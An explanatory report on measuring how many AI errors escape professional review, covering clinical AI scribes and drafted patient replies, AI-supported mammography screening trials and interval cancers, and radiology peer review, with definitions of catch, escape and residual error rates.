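# Measuring how many AI errors escape professional review

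## What an escaped error is and which rates can be measured

Many professionals now approve work that an AI system has drafted or decided. Doctors sign clinical notes and replies to patients, medical directors at insurance companies confirm refusals of treatment, lawyers file briefs, and journal reviewers pass papers. Sign-off is when the professional approves the AI's output and takes responsibility for it. An escaped error is an AI error that remains after sign-off.

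Official guidance relies heavily on professional review. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents bearing on AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the note. The documents that deal directly with scribes treat the AI's text as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. They make that review the central safeguard but seldom specify how to do it or how much time it should take. There is little evidence on how well the safeguard works. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026), an editorial, reported that clinicians had adopted the technology well ahead of robust evidence that it is safe. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found the same gap in law, where New York's courts and bar associations require careful review of AI-assisted filings but nobody has measured how often such review catches an error.

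### From the draft to the patient

Suppose a patient messages her doctor to ask how much of a drug she should take. The clinic's software drafts a reply that gives her old dose, which the doctor lowered at her last appointment. The doctor reads the draft between consultations, finds it clear and polite, and sends it, so the error has escaped review. The patient may take too much for months, or she may notice that the reply contradicts the label on the box and call the clinic, where someone corrects the dose but may not record the mistake.

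Clinics already use such drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of them published between 2023 and 2025. The live pilots were mainly in the inbox of Epic, a widely used medical records system. Clinicians in the pilots had to edit nearly every draft before sending it, but an edited draft can still contain an error, since a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose unchanged. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts were faulty, and the average physician missed two thirds of those. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and only one physician fixed all four. Ninety percent of the group agreed that the drafts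 were trustworthy.

An error can spread after sign-off. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that later notes copy a signed note, referrals summarise it, and billing codes and other AI tools draw on it, so one wrong dose can also appear in the next medication list. People may then discover the error far from where it arose. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the patient's drugs without the reasons for them. The clinician raised this in an online forum, where the issuing hospital would have little chance of counting it.

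### Five rates

In a hypothetical example, an AI drafts 1,000 replies, and 100 of them contain an error. Reviewers correct 70 of those errors and miss 30, so 30 of the 1,000 signed replies still contain an AI error. People later discover and record six of those 30 errors, or one in five.

| Rate | Definition | Question it answers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate | Share of AI outputs that contain an error before anyone reviews them | How reliable is the AI? | 10% |
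| Catch rate | Share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects | How effective is the review? | 70% |
| Escape fraction | Share of the AI's errors that survive review (one minus the catch rate) | How much does the review let through? | 30% |
| Residual error rate | Share of signed-off outputs that still contain an error | How far can a recipient rely on a signed output? | 3% |
| Recorded error rate | Share of signed-off outputs in which someone later finds an error and writes it down | How much has come to the organisation's notice? | 0.6% |

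The phrase "the errors that got through" could describe the 30%, the 3% or the 0.6%, which differ by a factor of up to fifty. The escape fraction is a percentage of the AI's errors, while the other two are percentages of all signed outputs.

A low residual rate is also weak evidence that the reviewer is good at catching errors. If an AI is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer corrects nothing, the residual rate is 3%, the same as in the example. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes this point formally for systems that send some answers to a reviewer and release the rest. For a given raw error rate and amount of review, the share of errors caught determines the residual rate. The paper therefore advises against comparing improvements in residual rates across populations with different raw error rates.

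In the portal simulation, four of the 18 drafts were faulty, which with an escape fraction of two thirds would put an error in about 15% of the replies sent. That 15% depends on how many faulty drafts the researchers chose to include, and nobody claims that 22% of drafts in a real inbox are faulty. The escape fraction is more likely to carry over to other settings, though it can also change, because reviewers may check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than in none. People may react less strongly, but a catch rate measured with alert reviewers and frequent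 errors is probably higher than the rate in routine work where errors are rare.

### The formula for the residual rate

Write p for the raw error rate, c for the catch rate, and i for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Then

residual rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)i

A share p of the outputs arrives with an error, and a share 1 − c of those errors survives review, which gives the first term. The remaining outputs, a share 1 − p, arrive correct, and the reviewer spoils a share i of them, which gives the second. Only the first term counts escaped AI errors. In the invented example it is 10% × 30% = 3%, and the example has so far assumed that reviewers never spoil a correct draft. If they spoiled 1% of the 900 correct drafts, nine more replies would go out wrong and the residual rate would rise to 3.9%. Either kind of error can harm the patient. A better AI or a more careful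 check reduces the first term, but reviewers who overrule correct drafts need a different remedy.

Lijo uses the first term alone and assumes that every repaired draft is sound, which makes noticing an error equivalent to correcting it. But a doctor may spot a wrong dose and replace it with another wrong dose, and the catch rate should exclude such cases. Williams describes measuring review with two rates that match the formula: how often people accept correct output (1 − i) and how often they catch incorrect output (c).

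*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) provides data for every term. In the study, 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with and without an AI's help. Their diagnoses were checked against pathologists' examination of tissue. The AI was wrong in 154 of 1,034 readings, and the endoscopist's final diagnosis was wrong in 99 of those, so the catch rate was 36%. The AI was right in the other 880, but the endoscopist's final diagnosis was wrong in 165 of them, so i was about 19%. The first term is therefore 9.6% and the second is 16.0%. In total, the endoscopists' final diagnoses were wrong in about a quarter of the readings, compared with 15% for the AI alone.

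These endoscopists formed their own diagnosis with an AI's advice beside it. A doctor who starts from a finished draft probably overrules correct output less often, so the 19% can't be used to estimate i at sign-off, but it does show that i can be too large to ignore. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* provides similar evidence. When clinicians in that study rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 33 of 104 cases, although the AI will also have been wrong in some of the other 71.

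The first term covers AI errors that remain after review, whether or not the AI caused the professional's mistake. Roser and colleagues found 99 readings in which both the AI and the final diagnosis were wrong. In 79 of them, the endoscopist had also been wrong in the round without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In a second group, the software generated suggestions but showed them to nobody, and physicians still gave the same diagnosis as a wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance. Estimating the extra harm from AI requires a comparison group like this, but counting escaped errors does not.

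### Ground truth

Counting errors requires ground truth, which is the best available evidence of the right answer, obtained independently of the AI and the reviewer. For the reply about the dose, this is the prescription. For a scan, it may be a tissue sample or a later diagnosis, and for a clinical note, it may be a recording of the consultation.

Even with good evidence, the count depends on what the checkers accept as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. The team instructed two AI models to dismiss every alleged error they defensibly could, and 31.3% of the notes still had at least one confirmed failure. When the team varied the instruction and the model on a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. No clinician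 had edited these notes, so all the figures are raw error rates. Multiplying a raw error rate by an escape fraction makes sense only if both use the same standard for errors. Combining a p that includes every trivial omission with a c that covers only dangerous mistakes gives a meaningless result.

The signed version cannot serve as ground truth, although it is the most convenient candidate because every organisation has it. An evaluator who compared the 1,000 drafts with the 1,000 signed replies and counted each correction as an AI error would find 70 errors, a raw error rate of 7%. The 30 drafts whose errors the doctors missed match their signed versions exactly, so the evaluator would count them as correct. The measured catch rate would be 100% however careless the doctors were.

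A closely related problem in studies of diagnostic tests is incorporation bias, in which knowing a test's result influences the standard used to judge the test. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, a plan for testing a rule that helps doctors diagnose heart failure, describes one way to avoid it. An expert panel first decides whether each patient has heart failure using a file that omits the items the rule uses, and then sees the rest. Similarly, a second reader judging an AI-drafted report needs to view the images and reach a verdict before seeing either the draft or the signed report.

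Omissions take still more work to find. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can look up the citation, but nothing in the text points to the missing precedent, so finding it requires redoing the research. Both the reviewer and an audit of the output alone will therefore undercount omissions.

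### Checking only some of the outputs

Ground truth is expensive, and most organisations obtain it for only a fraction of their outputs. Verification bias is the distortion that arises when the outputs they check differ from those they do not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains it with medical tests. If doctors perform the definitive examination only on patients whose first test was positive, the cases the first test missed stay hidden, and the test seems better at finding disease than it is. In one large study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive examination.

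The same problem can arise when people review AI output, with the reviewer in the place of the first test. If a hospital audits only the drafts its doctors flagged or changed, it will confirm many good catches. It won't find the errors in drafts they approved unchanged, so its catch rate will look excellent.

Selection can also make a measured error rate too high. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of 100 statements about heart treatment, all of which an AI checker had accepted. The experts did not know how software had rated the statements. The approver here was an AI, but selection has the same effect when the approver is human. The experts found errors in 27.3% of the statements that a second AI judge had disputed and in 2.2% of those drawn at random. Disputed statements were overrepresented in the sample,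 so the raw rate of five errors in 100 was too high, and the researchers' weighted estimate for all 14,274 accepted statements was 3.2%. Complaints and appeals resemble the disputed group because somebody already suspected a mistake.

### The records an organisation needs

To measure escapes, an organisation has to keep the AI's original output, the signed version, a mark showing that AI was used, and a count of all outputs. An auditor who has only the signed version and finds a wrong dose cannot tell whether the AI or the doctor introduced it, or how many errors the doctor removed. The mark separates AI-assisted work from the rest. Atiku cites guidance from Manitoba that notes should carry the words "Generated by" and the name of the scribe. The count is needed to calculate a rate, because six known errors are 0.6% of 1,000 replies but 0.06% of 10,000.

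The original AI output is the item most often missing. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that the edited note stays in the patient's record, while the raw AI version, the transcript and the recording are generally not kept for long. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compares real drafts with the notes that clinicians finalised, and says that little work of this kind exists.

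Some argue for deletion. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer, warns that keeping too much creates exposure in litigation, and Shah, a colleague, would file drafts under a retention policy and system logs separately from the medical record. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* opposes a proposal to keep transcripts so that clinicians or patients can validate AI-written summaries, arguing that clinics have never routinely recorded what doctors and patients say to each other. That is a fair point about consistency, but without the transcript an auditor has nothing to check the summary against. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (July 2026 version) advises buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps the audio, transcripts, user interactions and final outputs for audit, and to collect their own monitoring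 data independently of the manufacturer.

A clinic can check notes against audio only until the recording is deleted. According to Oman Observer, UCLA Health keeps recordings and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft stores those from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days. A clinic with a 14-day limit can still check signed notes against what the patient said if it draws its sample and finishes the comparison within two weeks of the visit.

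## Cancers diagnosed after an AI-supported mammogram was cleared

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, at fixed intervals. The interval is one and a half to two years in Sweden and three years in England. A radiologist reads the images and either recalls the woman for further tests or signs off the mammogram, which clears her until the next invitation.

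European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. In a Norwegian programme without AI, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that for 23% of the cancers detected at screening, one of the two readers had scored the mammogram as negative. When the readers disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, which is called arbitration in some countries and a consensus meeting in others. An AI can replace one reader, mark suspicious areas for a radiologist, or determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

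An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. Typically the woman feels a lump, a doctor takes a tissue sample, a pathologist finds cancer in it and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. None of these steps depends on the AI or on the radiologist who cleared her, so the diagnosis can serve as ground truth. However, the radiologist could not have consulted it at sign-off, whereas a doctor who approves a wrong dose could have checked the prescription.

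Another advantage of registries over complaints and audits of suspicious cases is that they record cancers in women whose mammograms raised no concern. No hospital would biopsy thousands of women with clear images, but many of the cancers among them are diagnosed over the next two years anyway, which removes much of the verification bias.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the largest trial of AI in cancer screening so far, used interval cancers as its main measure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the outcome for 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026).

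*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier paper from the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologist saw only after reading the images without them. Radiologists knew the score throughout and were told to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. The AI never cleared anyone by itself, and it did not analyse the control group's images.

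Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among the 52,872 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI support would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% fall in diagnoses after screening, but the data are also compatible with an 18% rise, so they do not establish a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

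Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The number of missed cancers probably fell by less than the gain in sensitivity implies. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening and those without found 262, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. The two groups were random and almost equal in size, so they should have had similar numbers of cancers. Chance aside, most of the remaining difference of 65 presumably reflects cancers in the control group that would surface at a later screening, or never. Lång and colleagues list overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, among the possible side effects still to be examined.

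MASAI compares two whole processes, which was a good design for deciding whether a screening programme should switch from one to the other, but it does not count the AI errors that radiologists let through. Any of the 82 women may have had a visible cancer that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked, which would be an escaped error. But the AI may instead have marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark, or the cancer may not have been visible on the image. The rate of 1.55 includes all three kinds of case. Subtracting it from the control group's 1.76 doesn't isolate the escaped errors either, because the control group's interval cancers arose without any AI. A process could let many AI errors through and still do better than double reading if the AI also marked enough cancers that two radiologists would have missed.

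The triage also made the number of radiologists who read a mammogram depend on the AI's score. If the software gave a visible cancer a score of 5, it did not mark the cancer, and only one radiologist read the mammogram. Radiologists could therefore catch a smaller share of the AI's worst mistakes than of its other mistakes, and an overall interval cancer rate cannot show that difference.

### Which interval cancers were visible on the mammogram

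Some interval cancers grow after the screening, and others are present but don't show on an X-ray. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, a study from the Australian programme, therefore treats interval cancers as potential misses that need individual review. Reviewers go back to each cleared mammogram and judge whether the cancer was visible on it.

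Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, did this for 46 interval cancers from Bergen, Norway, where the programme used three-dimensional mammography. Three experienced radiologists sorted the cases by consensus. The researchers also ran the old images through a newer version of Transpara, which the radiologists who first cleared the women had not had.

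| Reviewers' category | What the cleared mammogram showed at the cancer site | Cancers | AI marked the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | Obvious findings, a potential reader error | 8 (17%) | 5 |
| Minimal-sign significant | Subtle findings that would not necessarily warrant recall | 10 (22%) | 5 |
| Minimal-sign non-specific | Non-specific findings, recall not indicated | 9 (20%) | 5 |
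| True negative | Nothing that warranted recall | 19 (41%) | 1 |

The radiologists had missed 17%, 39% or 59% of these cancers, depending on what counts as a miss. The strictest definition is the fairest to the person who signed off, because the reviewers thought a competent radiologist might have cleared the women with subtle signs. By that definition, the radiologists missed eight cancers, and the AI failed to mark three of them. If the same radiologists had worked with this AI and still cleared those three women, the AI's three misses would have been escaped errors.

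Unlike the original readers, the reviewers in Bergen had the biopsy report, the images taken at diagnosis and the exact site of the tumour. A faint shadow looks more significant to someone who knows a cancer grew there, so this kind of review probably overstates how much an ordinary reader could have seen. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the share of missed cancers ranged from 4% to 40% depending on the method of review.

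Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), a Swiss team, tried to limit hindsight in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. They gave three radiologists the cleared mammograms, mixed with 90 normal ones, without telling them where any cancer was. If any of the three found a mammogram suspicious, all three discussed it and decided whether they would have sent the woman for further examination. The panel would have done so for 37 (31.1%) of the 119 interval cancers that the AI could also analyse, and the researchers call these potentially missed. The panel saw no abnormality worth pursuing in the other 82 (68.9%).

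The blinded Swiss reviewers found a larger share of misses than the Norwegian reviewers, who knew the answer. But the Swiss category covers any woman who needed further examination, so it probably includes some cancers that the Norwegians would have called subtle. Blinding was also incomplete. The radiologists received 242 mammograms from women who later had cancer and 90 normal ones. Cancer cases therefore made up nearly three quarters of the set, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in everyday screening, and readers recall more women when they expect cancer.

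The Swiss records also show that a potentially missed cancer does not necessarily mean a careless reading. At the original screening, doctors had sent 15 of the 37 women for further investigation, in some cases including a biopsy, and had not found the cancer. The mammogram readers had done their part in those 15 cases, and excluding them lowers the share of interval cancers that the readers may have missed from 31% to 18%.

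*Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, a larger Dutch study, gives a figure in between. It covers about 900,000 screenings over two decades, and its reviewers judged that 345 of 1,446 interval cancers (24%) had been visible at the last screening. It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that readers missed between a sixth and a third of interval cancers, and most interval cancers are not evidence that anyone made an error.

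### Arbitration in the NHS study

To separate the AI's errors from the reviewers', researchers need to know what the AI and each reviewer decided about each woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, reconstructed these decisions for 50,000 women from two London centres of the NHS, Britain's public health service. They took old mammograms, mostly from 2016, kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google. They excluded some women, mainly because the AI was not designed to handle their images, which left 45,602.

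One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that any reader wanted to recall. The researchers followed each centre's rule and had 22 of the centres' own readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. Their decisions did not affect patients. Some cases came with two human opinions, and others with one human opinion and the AI's boxes drawn on the image.

The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. By that demanding standard, the process with AI found 49.2% of cancers after arbitration, with a specificity of 96.8%, and the process with two human readers found 48.0%, with a specificity of 96.5%. As in MASAI, these figures describe whole processes, but here we can also use the published results to break down the process with AI.

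| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by neither the AI nor the first reader | AI recalled the woman and arbitrators overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 3 | 13 |
| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 136 | 92 | 28 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 155 | 52 |
| Total | 723 | 250 | 93 |

The AI or the first reader had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers (32.4%), which leaves 92 that neither flagged. Those 92 women would have gone home without arbitration. Their cases are the candidates for escaped errors, though most probably had no cancer visible on the mammogram. The Norwegian review allows a rough estimate of how many did. Of the 30 interval cancers in Bergen that the AI failed to locate, three were obvious in retrospect and another five were subtle. At the same rates, about 9 of the 92 would have been obvious, or 25 if subtle cancers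 are included. The real number may well be lower, since a three-year screening interval gives new cancers more time to appear than Norway's two years. The AI and the type of image also differed.

Three cancers in the table need no such estimate. The programme detected them at the original screening, and the first of the two human readers had not flagged them, so the second must have. When the AI took the second reader's place, neither the first reader nor the AI flagged them. These are the clearest escaped errors in the study, because a radiologist had seen something suspicious on the same images without hindsight.

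The 93 cancers in the last column were instead missed because arbitrators overruled the AI, which had correctly recalled the women. These cancers belong to the second term of the residual rate formula, the reviewer's own errors. Arbitration removed most of the AI's potential advantage. The share of interval cancers flagged fell from 32.4% before arbitration to 8.8% after, close to the 5.9% flagged by two human readers with arbitration.

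However, the AI sometimes flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong place on her mammogram. Experts had recorded the tumour's position for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue in such a box was correct to reject it. If a correct output has to point to the tumour, those 36 cases count as escaped errors, because the AI made an error and the arbitrators did not repair it. In the remaining 48, the AI had located at least one cancer, although in 20 of those it had also drawn boxes elsewhere. The choice of standard also affects the AI's measured performance without arbitrators. By itself, it flagged 27% of the interval cancers when recalling the woman was enough, but only 16% when the box had to be in the right place.

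The arbitrators' caution also had a benefit. They overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it flagged a woman without cancer for recall, so the catch rate for false alarms was 74% and the escape fraction 26%. These figures don't measure how well review catches cancers the AI misses. The first reader is the only safeguard against those, because a case that nobody flags never reaches the arbitrators. True alarms were also hard to pick out, since more than nine in ten arbitrated cases involved no cancer. Three quarters of the 93 women whose true alarms were overruled had earlier mammograms, which the readers could compare with the new one and the AI could not. Warren and colleagues suggest that some readers dismissed the alarm because they saw no change.

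Radiologists in a live trial were similarly reluctant to act on a flag from the AI alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women in Stockholm, and a panel decided by consensus which of the flagged women to recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panel recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

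Those percentages suggest that the panel dismissed too many of the AI's alarms, but they can't prove it. The panel may have picked out the few alarms with convincing signs, which would explain a high share of cancers among the recalled women, however many of the 95% it cleared also had cancer. The researchers note that the signs in the dismissed mammograms may have been less obvious to a radiologist. Data on interval cancers among the cleared women would help to decide between the explanations. The team promised that analysis once enough time had passed, but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

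### A count from routine use

The closest thing to a direct count of escaped errors comes from Johns Hopkins in the United States, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram with the AI's output on screen. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 mammograms read between August 2024 and February 2025. They knew where the AI placed its marks, what the radiologist decided and which patients were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

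The AI marked 175 of the 205 cancers, and radiologists recalled 172 of those women and cleared three. For the other 30 cancers, the AI rated the examination as low risk, marked another part of the breast, or otherwise left the cancer unmarked. Radiologists found 15 of these 30 and cleared the other 15. If every unmarked cancer counts as an AI error, the catch rate and the escape fraction were both 50%, and the residual rate was 15 in 24,427 mammograms, or about 0.6 per 1,000. The three marked cancers that radiologists cleared were reviewer errors.

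With only 30 unmarked cancers, the data are compatible with an escape fraction anywhere from a third to two thirds. Some of the 15 were probably invisible on the mammogram. Nine of the study's 18 interval cancers were found by MRI, a more sensitive scan that the hospital offers to women at high risk, rather than through symptoms. Excluding the invisible cancers would require a review like the one done in Bergen, and would lower the counts of both AI errors and escapes.

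The study also gives reason to doubt a common way of estimating how many interval cancers AI could prevent. Researchers often run an AI on the old mammograms of women with interval cancers and report that it marks about 30% of them. Ambinder and colleagues point out that this assumes a radiologist would act on the mark. In their three cases, the radiologist had the mark on screen but did not recall the woman. The AI had rated all three examinations as intermediate risk, as it did for about 35% of examinations without cancer, so the mark was weak evidence of cancer.

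Whether the AI missed a cancer depends partly on its threshold for calling an examination negative, so a screening AI's raw error rate means little without that threshold. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows that if the AI's threshold were set to call half of all examinations negative, it would also call 18.9% of the 1,812 interval cancers negative. If it were set to call 90% of examinations negative, that share would rise to 61.6%.

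### Delay and incomplete follow-up

Measuring errors by later diagnosis is slow. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then the manufacturer had a newer version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on the same Norwegian examinations. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. The upgrade helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding, so MASAI's interval cancer rate may be less out of date than its age suggests. Rerunning new software on stored images is a sensible way to check, if the software can process them.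 Subelack and colleagues had to exclude 123 of 242 cases because the AI could not process images from older machines.

Slow-growing cancers cause a larger gap. A tumour that a radiologist overlooks may cause no symptoms before the next screening, and if it is found then, it counts as a success of that screening. In the Dutch data, reviewers judged that 992 of 4,711 cancers found at a later screening (21%) had been missed at the previous one. Adding the 345 missed interval cancers gives 1,337 misses. Counting only interval cancers would have left out about three quarters of them. Warren and colleagues avoided this by following women through the next screening round. MASAI's interval cancer rate does not include such cases.

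Studies also lose track of some women during follow-up. Both London centres had fewer interval cancers in their local records than the national system reported, and Warren and colleagues had to add cases from other years to make up the shortfall. They also replaced younger women who had a normal mammogram and no later one, since nobody could confirm that they were free of cancer. This removes unconfirmed cases from the sample but assumes that women who stop attending resemble those who continue. Johns Hopkins relied on its own medical records, so a woman who moved away and was diagnosed elsewhere could count as healthy. The Swedish registry ran late, and Lång and colleagues checked the records of recalled women by hand.

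An immediate MRI scan could shorten the wait. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of 1,315 women with negative mammograms whom an AI rated as high risk. Over 27 months, interval cancers and other cancers found late occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women offered the extra scan and 26.1 per 1,000 of those not offered it. The scan evidently reveals many cancers long before symptoms appear. But an audit of escaped errors that selected women this way would leave out the most important group, because a woman whose cancer the AI overlooked is likely to have a low score and would not be scanned. An audit would also have to scan a random sample of low-scoring women, then check which of the cancers had been visible on the mammogram.

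Few other kinds of AI-assisted work have anything like a cancer registry. No authority records every wrong sentence in a clinical note or every precedent missing from a legal brief. Even in radiology, most scans are not part of a programme that re-examines the same people on a fixed date, so departments usually have to have a second radiologist look for what the first one missed.

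## Second readings of signed radiology reports

Radiologists call the second reading of a colleague's signed report peer review. The American College of Radiology runs the leading American programme, RADPEER. More than 18,000 radiologists in over 1,100 groups took part, according to the *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates* (2017). The College set it up before software could draft reports, but the same procedure works on reports that began as AI drafts.

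Peer reviewers judge the signed report, whether a person or an AI drafted it, so the error rate they find approximates the residual error rate. To find out which errors came from the AI, the hospital also needs the stored draft.

### How RADPEER works

Suppose a patient has a chest X-ray in March and another in September. The radiologist who reads the September images also opens the March images and the report a colleague signed, and so forms an opinion of that report. If the radiologist scores the earlier report, the American College of Radiology's *Understanding RADPEER* counts this as a peer review event. The method takes little extra work because nobody has to do an additional reading.

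*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the current scale. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means the report contains an understandable miss, and 3 means the miss was unacceptable. The letter "a" marks a discrepancy that is not clinically significant, and "b" marks one that is. Missing a faint nodule behind a rib might score 2b, and missing a large collapsed lung might score 3b. Older studies used a scale that ran to 4, on which 3 meant missing a diagnosis that radiologists should usually make and 4 meant missing one that they should almost always make.

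Departments differ in how they pick cases. In a Pennsylvania practice described by Diagnostic Imaging, physicians chose which reports to review. At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, according to Radiology Today, the department scored each radiologist on two random cases a day.

Even random selection covers only patients who return for another scan. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013) describes a pilot at outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, where software randomly selected cases that radiologists were reporting and looked for an earlier examination of the same kind. The sample therefore excluded patients who never needed another scan or had it elsewhere. The ten reviewers also skipped 24% of the 2,241 cases assigned to them, and four completed less than two thirds of theirs. Under time pressure, radiologists probably skip the most complex cases, where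 errors are more likely.

### When a discrepancy is an error

A discrepancy is a disagreement between the signed report and the later reading, and the later reader may be wrong. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) includes a French study of whole-body scans from 177 injured patients. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first reading, found injuries that the first reader had missed in 85 patients but overlooked injuries in 14.

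Some departments send discrepancies to a committee. In Edmonton, a committee examined all ten cases with a score of 3 or 4 and decided that every one was an error. Experts do not always agree so well. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites an evaluation in which several subspecialists judged 25 serious discrepancies. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.11 and 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

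Reviewers also disagree about what needs correcting in AI-written text. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists checked chest X-ray reports, some written by radiologists and some by an AI system called MAIRA-X. At least one reviewer marked 369 sentences in the AI's reports for correction, but two or more marked only 74 of these (20%). For the reports written by radiologists, the share was about 15%. An auditor who counted every objection as an error would get a far higher error rate than one who required two reviewers to agree.

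Many real discrepancies make little difference to the patient. In one American study in Geijer and Geijer's review, a second reader disagreed with the original report on 30% of 512 scans of abdominal and pelvic injuries, but the disagreement changed the patient's care in only 2.3%.

### Why the published rates differ so much

The Edmonton reviewers recorded a serious discrepancy, meaning a score of 3 or 4, in 0.6% of the reports they reviewed. External reviewers have found many more. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, by Merritt and Baram-Clothier, covers more than 12,600 readings by 42 radiologists in five American group practices. A panel of experienced academic radiologists reviewed 200 to 300 randomly selected cases from each radiologist and found significant errors in 3.5% of readings. Individual radiologists' rates ranged from below 1% to above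 7%. Merritt and Baram-Clothier say that external rates are up to ten times those from RADPEER and conclude that external review is more objective. The American Medical Foundation for Peer Review and Education carried out the reviews and has an interest in that conclusion because it provides such reviews.

Geijer and Geijer found 46 studies of double reading outside screening, which reported significant discrepancies at rates from 0.4% to 22%. They attribute most of the variation to the setting. Scans of badly injured patients produced many discrepancies, as did second readings by a specialist in the relevant part of the body. But in the specialist studies, the second reader's opinion was usually the standard of truth, so every disagreement counted as the first reader's error.

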